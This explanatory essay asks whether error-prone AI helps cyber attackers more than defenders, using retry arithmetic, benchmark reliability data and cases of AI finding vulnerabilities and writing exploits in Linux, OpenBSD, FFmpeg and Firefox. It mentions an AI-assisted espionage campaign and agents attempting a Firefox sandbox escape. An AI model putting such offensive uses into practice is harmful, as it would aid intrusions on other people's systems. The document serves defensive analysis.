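# Why AI errors may cost defenders more than attackers

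## What is being claimed about attackers, defenders and unreliable AI?

In computer security, attackers try to break into or disrupt other people's systems, and defenders try to prevent this and repair any damage. Both sides now use artificial intelligence (AI), which makes mistakes. Several security researchers have argued that these mistakes hurt defenders more than attackers. An attacker who fails can usually try again, and may need to succeed only once. A defender has to be right repeatedly, on machines that other people are using. If the researchers are right, AI that is often wrong will become useful for attack before it becomes useful for defense.

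A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause damage. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability.

Suppose a criminal asks a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) for twenty exploits against a company's web servers, and one in five works. The criminal tests all twenty on a private copy of the server software and keeps the four that work. Now suppose the company lets an equally fallible model patch its own twenty servers overnight, and nobody checks the work. The model patches four servers correctly and leaves the other sixteen vulnerable or unable to run. Even a model that got nineteen of the twenty patches right would leave the company with one vulnerable or broken server. The example favors the criminal,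 who can easily tell good output from bad, while the company skipped the checks that would have let it do the same. Much of the disagreement is about how often real attacks and defenses look like this.

### Where the saying comes from

The argument is usually summarized as an attacker having to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. It is much older than current AI systems. An early version appears in *Computer Security* (1979), by Roger Schell, a lieutenant colonel in the US Air Force. The article began as a talk at an Air War College symposium the year before, according to Air University Review (1979), the journal that printed it.

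Schell had served on "tiger teams", groups with official permission to break into supposedly secure military computers. In every case he took part in, the team found serious weaknesses within hours or days. After Honeywell corrected the flaws that one team had reported in its Multics system, the team broke in again through a flaw the corrections had introduced. Schell concluded that finding and patching holes one at a time was a poor way to get security, since the designer has to find all of them and the enemy needs "but one remaining hole". He also argued that new attackers tended to find new holes even after earlier teams had found all they could, and that an attacker could perfect a method on a similar computer before using it on the target. He proposed routing all access to information through a small "security kernel", so that less of the system had to be right and its designers could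 check that part against a mathematical model.

The famous wording came five years later, from outside computing. In October 1984 the Irish Republican Army (IRA), a paramilitary group fighting British rule in Northern Ireland, bombed the Brighton hotel where Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher was staying. The bomb killed five people but left Thatcher unhurt. The IRA claimed responsibility later that morning, as TheJournal.ie recounts. In the text reprinted by the republican newspaper An Phoblacht (2016), the IRA conceded that it had been unlucky that day but added that "we only have to be lucky once", while the other side would have to be lucky "always".

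Security writers picked up both ideas. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson imagined an IRA man who wants the British Army's list of informers in Belfast. He compared the defender's position to policing the Wild West, where the men in black hats "can strike anywhere" and the men in white hats have to defend everywhere. A year later, Michael Howard and David LeBlanc included a section on the idea in their programming manual *Writing Secure Code*. O'Reilly's contents page for the book lists the section as "The Attacker's Advantage and the Defender's Dilemma", and its first principle is that the defender must defend all points while the attacker can choose the weakest.

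In 2017 the security researcher known as the grugq paraphrased the IRA line on a conference slide and added that eternal defense and eternal offense are both bound to lose at some point. Most people who use the line leave out that remark. The Brighton case fits it too, since Patrick Magee served a prison sentence for the bombing.

### Three claims in one

People who repeat the saying tend to run together three claims that can be true or false separately.

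The IRA's point was that an attacker who fails can accept the loss and try again, while the defender has to stop each new attempt regardless of past successes. This retry claim depends on how much the attacker loses by failing.

Schell's sentence is about coverage. A system has many ways in, and the defender must close them all, while the attacker needs to find only one that is still open. This claim would hold even if the attacker had only one attempt, provided they chose the right spot. It is weaker when a system has few ways in, which is why Schell wanted a small kernel.

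The uptime claim is that defenders must keep systems running while they act to protect them. It has no counterpart in the Brighton statement, and it applies even when there is no attacker. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed computers around the world. In the UK government's *cyber is a poster child for growth* speech, a British minister recalled grounded flights, disrupted hospital appointments and family doctors' services cut off, and pointed out that there had been no attack.

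The distinction matters for AI because errors have different effects under each claim. If an exploit fails, the attacker only has to try again. A model that overlooks a flaw in the defender's software leaves a gap in coverage that the defender may not discover until someone uses it. A model that wrongly shuts down a healthy server causes the kind of outage the defender was trying to prevent.

### Lohn's two advantages

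All three claims bear on the offense-defense balance, meaning how much easier or cheaper it is to attack than to defend, or the reverse. The political scientist Robert Jervis introduced the theory in 1978 to judge how likely states are to fight. When defending is easier, neither side has much to gain by striking. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Andrew Lohn (2025) notes that a rule of thumb for ground war has the invader needing three times the defender's numbers, whereas in computer security many people believe the attacker has the edge, though there is no consensus. He doubts that anyone can usefully define a single balance, since it can be measured in money, damage, coercive leverage or inconvenience, and he thinks it is better to ask which way AI moves it.

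Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, collected nine arguments that earlier writers had made for an offensive advantage and nine for a defensive one. He considered how AI might affect each argument but did not try to settle which were right. Two entries on the offensive list, "Attackers only need one success" and "Defense requires reliability", match the retry claim and the uptime claim, respectively, fairly well. Parts of the coverage claim appear under other entries. An attacker may steal data, deface a website or flip a circuit breaker, whichever is convenient, while the defender has to guard against all of these.

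His "one success" argument applies to whole campaigns rather than single actions. Within a campaign, the attacker must get past every defense in the way, which is why "Attackers must penetrate all defenses" is on the defensive list. But many goals require only one successful campaign, and a failed one usually does the attacker little harm. If AI lets attackers run more campaigns in the same time, defenders have to stop a larger share of them to keep the number of break-ins the same.

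Lohn adds a thought experiment about two AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps by using tools such as a command line. A superior defensive agent identifies and deals with a million likely vulnerabilities and attack techniques, while an inferior offensive agent comes up with only a thousand. If even one of the thousand is missing from the million, the weaker agent has found an approach that may work. The weaker agent has this chance if both agents draw more or less at random from a large pool. If the better agent instead finds everything the weaker one finds and more, the attacker needs an agent as good as the defender's. Which case is closer to the truth is an empirical question about how much the discoveries of different AI systems overlap. An attack that needs several new techniques together is harder still.

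Attackers also cannot always retry freely. A failed attempt sets the attacker back if it alerts the defender and reveals the attacker's techniques or infrastructure. An attacker with a deadline has limited time to retry, so a defender may need only a few successes to hold out until a crisis is over or until the data worth corrupting is final. An attacker who wants to stay inside a network, such as a spy, has to succeed again each time the defender finds and expels them.

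Lohn gives practical reasons for the claim that "Defense requires reliability." Defenders cannot keep taking systems offline or restarting them to install updates, and the updates must not slow the systems down or crash them, as a CrowdStrike update did. Users' patience and service contracts limit how fast defenders can act, so they may not be able to use all the speed that AI offers. Attackers suffer less from unreliable tools because they can tolerate failures, although a failure may still reveal their intentions.

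He does not treat this disadvantage as permanent. Organizations often patch far more slowly than they need to, sometimes because they have too few people to get through a long list of fixes. AI that could work through the list, or make defenders more confident that an update is safe, would make networks much more secure.

The advantages listed for defenders are real. Defenders design the network and can record almost anything that happens on it. They can also run large AI models on their own hardware, while an intruder who does the same inside a victim's network risks discovery. Lohn finds the field too varied for one answer and does not conclude that either side has the overall advantage.

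### The step to AI

None of the three claims depends on AI. With AI, however, both sides could use the same model, with the same error rate, and get very different value from it. In *Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first*, bulutmf makes this point most directly, arguing that attackers can tolerate being wrong a lot and defenders cannot.

The mechanism is variation in a language model's answers. The same request gets different answers on different runs, and one in ten may be much better than the rest. An attacker writing a deceptive email can ask for twenty versions, pick the best, touch it up and send it. An invented fact in a discarded draft does the attacker almost no harm. The chosen version also only has to work in one situation. bulutmf gives the example of the fraud against the engineering firm Arup in early 2024, in which criminals obtained $25 million using a fake video of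 the chief financial officer that only had to be convincing for one call.

A security operations center (SOC), the team and tools that watch an organization's systems, sort alerts and respond to intrusions, can't simply discard the same model's failures as an attacker can. An invented detail in an incident summary misdirects responders. A false positive, an alarm about something harmless, takes up an analyst's time, and a false negative, a real problem that the system misses, may leave an intruder in place. An agent with authority to act can disconnect the wrong machine. After enough of these errors, bulutmf argues, staff stop relying on the tool even when it is right.

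The essay's standard for both human analysts and AI systems is behavior that people can test and audit and that stays within safe limits. AI doesn't have to be perfect, since human analysts also get tired, overlook signals and disagree about the same alert. But bulutmf expects organizations to hold automation to a stricter standard than staff. An AI agent that isolates the wrong machine tends to be removed from the system, while an analyst who makes the same mistake faces a review. That is partly reasonable, because automation can repeat a mistake at scale. Defenders also face a risk that has little to do with ordinary error, since an AI system inside the defenses gives an adversary one more thing to manipulate.

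The phrase "the same error rate" needs care because the attacker and the defender in these examples use the model for different jobs. The jobs differ in whether someone can sort good output from bad before it has any effect. Defenders can often do this too. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that found an exploitable vulnerability in the database software SQLite, worked alongside automated testing tools and human reviewers who checked its claims. Attackers can't do it when the only way to test an exploit is to run it against a live system that someone is watching. So the defensible claim is that output is easy to sort more often in attackers' jobs than in defenders' jobs. bulutmf accepts most of this, and expects defenders to do well in the long run if they build limits, checks and ways of undoing mistakes around the model, because they control the sensors and the points of enforcement.

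Policy and academic researchers have made much the same argument. Caleb Withers writes in *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that unreliability is "more tolerable for attackers". Defenders who adopt an unreliable system risk disrupting their own business, while attackers can accept many failures if the successes bring large gains, especially if they do not mind collateral damage.

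Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, expect AI to benefit attackers more in the short term, partly because defenders can tolerate so little failure that they can make only limited use of error-prone AI where it matters most. Their review of the field found that AI had advanced automation in threat detection and SOC work, but that defenders had not widely used it to rank or fix vulnerabilities. We would expect roughly this pattern if the uptime claim is right, since defenders would let AI monitor systems before letting it change them, but immature tools could explain it just as well.

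These are forecasts, and the earlier record points the other way. Withers himself thinks that AI had, on balance, helped defenders up to 2025. He says he gives the offensive scenario more space because of its implications for national security, not necessarily because the evidence for it is stronger. Defenders have also relied for years on imperfect machine-learning systems to detect malicious software. This counts against the view that fallible AI is useless in defense, but less against the worry about general-purpose models that act on their own findings.

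In January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that participants expected AI to make defenders better at finding and patching vulnerabilities. The participants also thought that AI systems not yet reliable over long tasks might still speed up attacks, because a short period of autonomy could be enough.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) lists claims of an asymmetry between attackers and defenders, including the claim that attackers can quickly rerun AI-generated attempts, and objects to settling them by risk modeling alone. It proposes pairing attack and defense in the same experiment, measuring how long each side takes to succeed, and gradually adding the obstacles that defenders meet in practice, such as staged patch releases and conflicting software packages.

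## How much does an error matter to someone who can try again?

Simple arithmetic puts numbers on the retry claim. Let p be the per-attempt success rate, the chance that a single try at a task succeeds. Each try fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries have no influence on one another, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds is the remainder:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

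The name pass@k comes from tests of code-writing models. HumanEval, a set of programming problems, was the first benchmark to define the measure, according to *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025).

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a certain make of server on 5% of its tries. The chance that fifty tries all fail is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the attacker has a 92% chance of getting in at least once. Even with fourteen tries, the attacker is more likely than not to get in.

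If each try succeeds with probability p, the average number of tries per success, N, is 1/p. The attacker always makes one try, and with probability 1 − p it fails and the attacker has to start over, so N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p. At a 5% success rate, the attacker needs twenty tries on average, though with a limit of twenty tries, more than a third of attackers would fail every time. If failed tries have little consequence for the attacker, a higher error rate increases the number of tries needed but doesn't prevent the break-in. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time needs, on average, five times as many tries per break-in as one that succeeds 5% of the time.

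Someone who can't afford a single failure needs a different number, the chance that all k tries succeed:

pass^k = p^k

Say a company lets an AI system make 500 decisions about which machines to disconnect, and each decision has a 99% chance of being right. The chance that all 500 are right is 0.99^500, which is under 1%. At 99.9% accuracy, that chance is 61%. To reach the 92% that the attacker got from an agent that fails 19 times in 20, the company would need a system that makes about one error in 6,200 decisions.

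I chose these numbers to show the gap at its widest.

Few companies need 500 perfect decisions in a row, since staff can reverse most wrong ones with only some annoyance. Both formulas also apply to attackers and defenders alike. A criminal whose break-in takes ten steps, each with a 90% chance of working, gets through all ten only 35% of the time. A maintainer looking for flaws in their own code can run the search fifty times and needs only one good result. The dispute about attackers and defenders is therefore partly about how often each side faces each kind of task.

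### When the same tries keep failing

Both formulas assume that each try succeeds or fails independently of the others. Suppose instead that the agent has a 10% chance per try of breaching any server in one half of the group and no chance of breaching those in the other half, perhaps because their owners have installed a patch. The average success rate is still 5%. But with fifty tries at every server, the attacker breaches nearly all of the weak half and none of the rest, or about 50% of the servers instead of 92%. Five thousand tries at each would still breach only about half. The patch creates a common-mode failure for the attacker, in which a single cause makes many attempts fail.

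Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that this kind of loss is general. They assume that all tries at a problem share a hidden success rate, which varies between problems. The chance that every try fails rises faster and faster as the hidden rate falls, so a mix of easy and hard problems produces more complete failures than a uniform set with the same average. The textbook value of pass@k is therefore an upper bound, and real results fall below it whenever difficulty varies. Even a little variation is enough to cause a loss. In the example, the correlation between two tries at the same server is only about 0.05 by their definition.

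An attacker who doesn't care which server they breach can regain the 92% chance of at least one success by trying fifty randomly picked servers once each, because every try then has a 5% chance again. An attacker who fails fifty times at a single server can also be more than 99% sure that it is in the half the agent never breaches, and move on. The textbook formula therefore fits a criminal who will take any victim much better than a spy who needs one particular ministry's network.

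### What thousands of tries achieved

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave AI models up to 10,000 separate tries at each problem in mathematics and programming, and measured coverage, the share of problems a model solved at least once. One of their five benchmarks, SWE-bench Lite, uses real bug reports from open-source projects and counts a fix if it passes the project's tests. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one try each. With 250 tries, the limit on this benchmark, it fixed 56%, more than the 43% that the best system then available fixed with one try.

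Retries also made a cheap model competitive. Five tries per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the bugs and cost $10.80 for the whole test, while a single try with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, fixed 26.7% and cost $51. The most extreme gain came from Gemma-2B, a very small model, which solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one try and 7.1% with 10,000. But retrying helps only if each try has some chance of success. The Pythia models, which Brown and colleagues suspect had seen less code in training, solved none of the same problems in 10,000 tries.

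The DeepSeek figures show that the model tended to fail repeatedly on the same bugs. If each try had an independent 15.9% chance of success, five tries should have fixed 58% of the bugs. The model fixed half that many in five tries, and needed 250 to reach 56%.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the shortfall in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They found that the textbook formula holds on any single problem, where each further try cuts the remaining chance of failure by the same fraction. Averaged over a whole set of problems, progress is much slower and follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in tries removes roughly the same fraction of what is left unsolved. Both patterns can hold if the set contains enough problems on which the model's success rate is tiny. The model solves the easy problems within a few tries, and nearly all later tries go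 to the very hard ones.

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, has an average success rate of 27% per try on 128 problems from a mathematics test called MATH. Its success rates on the individual problems imply that ten tries would solve 61% of them, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96%. A second model, Gemma-7B, tended to get stuck on the same problems, which limits the benefit of switching models (the two models' success rates had a correlation of 0.80).

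Real attackers may do better than these experiments suggest, because they can learn from failures. Brown and colleagues kept each try separate, and expected that models would do better if they could see feedback from their earlier tries. An agent that reads an error message and changes its approach is no longer repeating the same try, so Bay and Yearick's upper bound doesn't apply to it.

Training can raise a model's success rate on one try while lowering the share of problems it solves in 256 tries, as *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains. (RLVR is a training method that rewards a model for answers an automatic check accepts.) A new version that looks better on an ordinary benchmark could therefore be worse for someone who plans to retry hundreds of times.

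### Getting the same task right every time

Researchers have measured pass^k mostly on office work and customer service, so the evidence applies to security only by analogy. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced the measure in *τ-bench* to test whether an agent could serve customers consistently. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return a water bottle and exchange a lamp. The agent talks to this customer, follows a written store policy and uses tools to look up and change orders. A program then checks that the final database matches the correct one and that the agent gave the customer the information they needed. Yao and colleagues left out methods in which an agent reflects on a failed attempt and starts again, because they argued that a real agent has only one chance to serve the customer.

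GPT-4o, the best model tested, completed 61% of the retail tasks on a single try. When it tried each task eight times, it succeeded every time on fewer than 25% of them. That share looks low to anyone who needs consistency, but it would have been only 2% if every try at every task had the same independent 61% chance of success. Instead, the model could do some tasks nearly every time and others only rarely.

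Models have since improved a great deal on these tasks. *τ-knowledge*, a post by Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports that leading models routinely score above 80% on single tries in the older domains. Some of the remaining failures may come from errors in the benchmark. A Princeton leaderboard page, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. A task with a wrong answer key would look like a task the model can never do, and would make failures seem more correlated than they are.

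*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added a harder domain, τ-Banking, in which the agent has to find the relevant rules, and some of its own tools, in a collection of 698 documents. An average task takes more than nine tool calls. At first, the best system completed 25.5% of the tasks on one try, and none completed more than 13.4% in all four of four tries. Sierra later measured GPT-5.5 at 37.4% on one try and 20.6% on all four. By December 2026, the highest score listed in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* was 51.3%, for Qwen3.8 Max, with Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 less than a point behind. Those are single-try scores, so they don't show how often the newest models would get the same task right four times in a row.

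Other recent benchmarks report repeated runs of newer models. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports twenty runs of each of 507 business tasks. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) uses eight runs of auditing tasks, and *cua-speedrun* (2026) includes five runs of 50 tasks on an ordinary computer desktop. The figures in parentheses are what the two formulas would give if every try were independent and every task equally hard.

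| Source and model | Tries | One try | At least one success | All successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | 79.1% (about 100%) | 47.5% (0.03%) |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | 59.2% | 88.6% (about 100%) | 25.4% (0.003%) |
| *FinancialAuditBench*, Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 69% | 87% (99.99%) | 44% (5%) |
| *FinancialAuditBench*, GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 44% | 76% (99%) | 13% (0.1%) |
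| *cua-speedrun*, GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 87.2% | 88% (about 100%) | 84% (50%) |

In every row, retrying raised the success rate less than the textbook formula predicts, and requiring success on every run lowered it less. Claude Opus 5 got the same result in all twenty runs on 347 of the 507 business tasks, succeeding every time on 241 and failing every time on 106. On the desktop tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all five runs on 42, in four runs on two, and in none on six, so four extra tries raised its success rate by less than one percentage point.

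Models with similar average scores can differ a lot in how consistently they succeed. On *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, a test of software engineering in unfamiliar code, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks on 26.6% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on 23.4%. Over five runs at each task, Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once and nine every time. GPT-6 Astra fully solved 36 at least once and 15 every time. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) recommends Claude Opus 5.5 to users who can check several attempts and GPT-6 Astra to users who need a single attempt to be right. An attacker with a private test server might therefore reasonably choose a different model from a defender who has no way to check the work.

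The table understates how hard defenders' actual work is because it repeats the same task, while a security team's 500 decisions concern 500 different alerts. If someone gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight different auditing tasks picked at random, its chance of getting all eight right would be 0.69^8, or 5%, compared with the 44% it achieves on eight runs of one task. The textbook formula applies when the tasks vary, as it did for the criminal who tries fifty different servers, but here the variety lowers the chance of success.

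Defenders can gain from correlated failures if they know where the failures occur. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an accuracy score can't distinguish an agent that fails on particular tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. A company could give those particular tasks to its staff and let the agent do the rest, but if the failures were random, it would have to check everything.

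### Knowing a success when it comes

All the figures for "at least one success" assume that somebody can tell which try succeeded. If two or three of fifty draft exploits work, an attacker who can test them all will find a working one. Without testing, the attacker has to pick one at random and has about a 5% chance of picking one that works, the same as if the model had written a single draft. A verifier is any check that separates successes from failures, such as a crash, a test suite or a human reviewer.

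Brown and colleagues measured how much repeated tries help without a good way to check the answers. When they raised the number of tries from 100 to 10,000 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the MATH problems, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They needed the answer key to measure this. When they chose an answer without the key, by taking the most common one or by having another model score the candidates, the best improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. For most problems, these methods failed to pick out a correct answer that the model had produced.

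If a model's most common answer to a problem is wrong, drawing more samples makes voting more likely to select it, even when the right answer is among the samples, as Bay and Yearick show. Newer work finds a similar gap with trained selection methods. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from eight samples to sixteen raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, from 60.3% to 68.9% on a hard set, while the share of correct final answers stayed at about 38%. According to *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026), a user needs some further signal to choose reliably, such as running the code or checking a proof.

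Most verifiers make mistakes too, and Iyengar derives a formula for what the mistakes cost. Suppose the verifier accepts a share t of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones, and the user submits one accepted answer at random. As the number of tries grows, the chance that the submitted answer is correct approaches

tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

and more tries can't lift it any higher. Take a model that is right 5% of the time and a verifier that accepts every correct answer. If the verifier also accepts 1% of wrong answers, the ceiling is 84%. If it accepts 5% of them, the ceiling is 51%, because wrong answers are so numerous that even a small share of them rivals the correct ones. With a model that is right 90% of the time, the same verifier would allow more than 99%. So people who rely on many tries with a poor model, as the attacker in the retry argument does, depend most on a clean signal.

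Attackers may also be able to avoid the ceiling, which applies only to someone who must commit to one answer, as a company usually does when it installs a patch. If an attacker's test wrongly passes a few exploits, the attacker can still try every exploit that passed and see which ones work, as long as being noticed doesn't matter.

An obvious remedy is to add more verifiers, and *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) combines several imperfect ones. This helps only to the extent that the verifiers make different mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics test were each accepted by at least six of eight AI judges, and that majority voting among judges can make the accepted answers less trustworthy. He also confirmed, on three programming benchmarks, that tests let through a larger share of wrong answers when a more capable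 model writes the answers.

### The signals each side gets

An attacker can usually tell when an exploit has worked, because they get a command prompt on the other machine or a file they had no permission to read. They don't need to understand why it worked, and one success is enough to show that a way in exists.

A defender can't establish from a single observation that no way in exists, because that is a claim about every input and every configuration. Repeated searching helps only to a degree. Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that a piece of software contains a serious flaw, and has an AI reviewer that finds such a flaw on 20% of tries. If ten independent reviews find nothing, the team can lower its estimate to about 10%. But suppose the reviewer finds half of such flaws on 40% of tries and never finds the other half. Its average is still 20%, but ten reviews that find nothing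 now lower the estimate only to about a third, and further reviews by the same model would barely lower it more. The team can't tell from these results which kind of reviewer it has.

Attackers don't always get a clear signal, though. An exploit that works on a private copy can fail on a target with different settings. The writer of a deceptive email finds out whether it is convincing only when someone falls for it. Stolen data is even harder to judge, because its value may depend on whether it is genuine and what is already public. bulutmf recounts that in the espionage campaign Anthropic reported in November 2025, the attackers' AI sometimes invented credentials and presented public information as secret. An attacker can quickly detect a false password by trying to log in, but may need an expert to judge whether a document is worth anything. An agent that produces a thousand worthless documents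 an hour could take up a lot of experts' time.

*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* points out that a check on finished work doesn't automatically help in choosing among unfinished pieces. This creates a related problem in long intrusions, where an agent deciding which of five machines to move to next may learn only many steps later that it chose badly.

Defenders also have some very good verifiers. A maintainer who searches their own code for flaws sees the same crash that an attacker would. If they already have an exploit, they can run it against the patched program to check whether the patch stops it, but this test doesn't show whether the patch stops variants or breaks other parts of the program.

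Test suites check more, but they can reject good patches and accept bad ones. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same fix, and some of these tests occasionally rejected the official solution. In 35 of 122 competitive programming problems, supposedly correct solutions failed the tests. When tests reject a good patch, the defender has to try again, which AI makes easy. Accepting a bad patch is much more dangerous, because nobody has a reason to look at it again.

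The clearest signal available to a defender is a formal proof. A proof checker such as Lean checks every step, so a defender can let an unreliable model write thousands of attempted proofs and keep any one that passes. Like an attacker, the defender then needs only one success, and failed attempts use only computing time. However, the proof covers only the property that someone wrote down, and the system may still have weaknesses outside it. This limitation matters less when the critical part of the system is small, which is why Schell wanted a security kernel in 1979.

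Even an imperfect check can greatly improve a defender's chance of avoiding errors. The earlier system, which is right 99% of the time, has under a 1% chance of getting 500 decisions in a row right. If a reviewer catches nine in ten of its errors before they take effect, and doesn't spoil any correct decisions, the error rate drops to 0.1% and the chance of 500 correct decisions rises to 61%. A second AI model that shares the first one's blind spots will catch fewer errors, and the company may not find out how many fewer until a missed error causes damage.

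## Does error-prone bug finding help attackers more than maintainers?

Attackers and the people who maintain software both search it for vulnerabilities. To block an attack, the maintainers need to find the same flaw the attacker finds.

Anderson gave a numerical example of this in 2001, in which the British Army's software has a million bugs and a tester needs a billion hours, on average, to find any particular one. Paddy, an IRA man who wants the list of informers, has a day job and can test the software for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who has to stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year.

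With so many bugs, a tester finds one about every thousand hours, so Paddy finds about one a year. Anderson wrote that Brian would find 100,000 in that time and have a 10% chance of having found Paddy's, but both figures are ten times too high given Anderson's own inputs. Brian's ten million hours yield about 10,000 bugs, or 1% of the total, so he has only a 1% chance of having found Paddy's. Anderson expected him to find it within ten years, but the chance by then is still under 10%, and Brian would need about 69 years to reach 50%. The corrected figures strengthen Anderson's argument.

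Paddy also keeps finding more bugs. Even if Brian had found 90% of all the bugs in the software, by the pass^k formula he would have only a 35% chance of having found all ten that Paddy finds in ten years. Anderson also expected Brian to send Microsoft so many reports that the company would start ignoring them.

Anderson considered three ways defenders might overcome the attacker's advantage. First, perhaps only 1% of the bugs affect security. Paddy would then need a hundred volunteers, but together they would still do only a hundredth of Brian's testing. Second, a single change, such as a better compiler, might remove a whole class of bugs at once. Third, designers could keep the critical part of the system very small, as Schell had proposed. With only 100 bugs, each as hard to find as before, Paddy would take 10,000 years on average to find his first. However, Anderson thought the software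 market would resist keeping the critical part so small.

The example assumes that all bugs are equally hard to find. Suppose instead that 500 easy bugs account for half of the bugs a tester runs into, and that the rest are twice as hard to find as Anderson assumed. Paddy still finds one bug a year at first, but Brian finds nearly all the easy ones in his first year, so his chance of having found Paddy's bug rises from 1% to about 50%. Once Brian's side has fixed the easy bugs, Paddy finds one every two years, and Brian has rarely found it.

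Lohn's contest between an attacker with a thousand ideas and a defender who has dealt with a million also depends on how much their ideas overlap. If both sides draw at random and the defender has missed only 1,000 workable ideas, the attacker has a 63% chance of having at least one of them. If the defender finds everything the attacker finds, the chance is zero.

### What repeated searches have found

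In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, the security researcher Heelan (2025) measured how often an AI model would find a flaw he had already found by hand. The flaw was in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. It was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory after freeing it. Heelan gave OpenAI's o3 model about 3,300 lines of the surrounding code, told it to look for use-after-free flaws, and repeated the request 100 times.

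o3 found the flaw in 8 runs, saw no bug in 66 and reported a false one in 28. (These add up to 102, so at least one count is slightly off.) Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it three times in 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never did. At o3's rate, nine runs give a better than even chance of finding the flaw, but only about one report in four or five is correct.

When Heelan gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, it found the known flaw only once in 100 runs. While reading the other reports, he came across a similar flaw that nobody had reported. He put the ratio of useful reports to noise at about 1 to 50, and he had to sort them himself because he had given o3 no tools to test its guesses. In a reply to a reader, he argued that it wouldn't matter if 99% of the output was nonsense, as long as something could filter it.

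Heelan also learned from the new report that his proposed fix for the first flaw was incomplete. Some of o3's earlier reports had included this point, but he doubted he would have read so many reports, most of them wrong, carefully enough to notice it.

By 2026, AI agents were doing much of this filtering. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched for flaws with a model it had released only to selected organizations. The agent reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, and runs the program to check. It then reports either that it found nothing or that it found a bug, with a demonstration others can repeat. Another copy of the model checks whether the bug is real and worth attention.

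A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000. They produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video library, cost about $10,000 and found a 16-year-old flaw, among others.

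Carlini and colleagues had not yet seen a false positive in the FFmpeg work. Mozilla had received 112 reports of Firefox bugs from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all of the bugs were real. Both searches relied on AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects when a program misuses memory. The researchers looked mainly for memory errors, partly because they are easy to confirm. AddressSanitizer doesn't detect mistakes in the rules about who may read a file, so we should not expect the same accuracy for those bugs.

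An attacker with access to the same model could run the same search for the same price, but would then have to turn the bug into an exploit. Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit, and the model failed to exploit a flaw in a program that runs virtual machines. But it produced 181 working exploits for a set of flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, whereas Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts.

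Mozilla, which maintains Firefox, reports in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that its earlier trials with models such as GPT-4 produced too many false positives for wide use. It then built a system in which each agent searches one file and writes and runs test cases. The system also removes duplicate reports and tracks each bug until Mozilla ships a fix. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mythos Preview had found 271 of the 423, all fixed in a single Firefox release.

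SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* inferred from the small number of public credits that many of the bugs were probably minor. Mozilla later reported that it had rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla gives a high rating when a test shows certain memory errors, usually without trying to write an exploit, so the rating doesn't mean that someone could break into a computer with that bug alone. Skipping the exploit saves effort and lowers the risk of dismissing a dangerous bug. An attacker with the same 180 bugs would still have to work out which ones were usable, and would usually have to combine several.

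In the past, researchers escaped Firefox's sandbox, which isolates the code that displays websites, by altering shared objects in the browser's privileged process. Mozilla froze those objects by default instead of fixing each case separately, and its logs show the AI agents trying this route many times and failing. Freezing the objects is Anderson's second way out, where one change removes a whole class of bugs.

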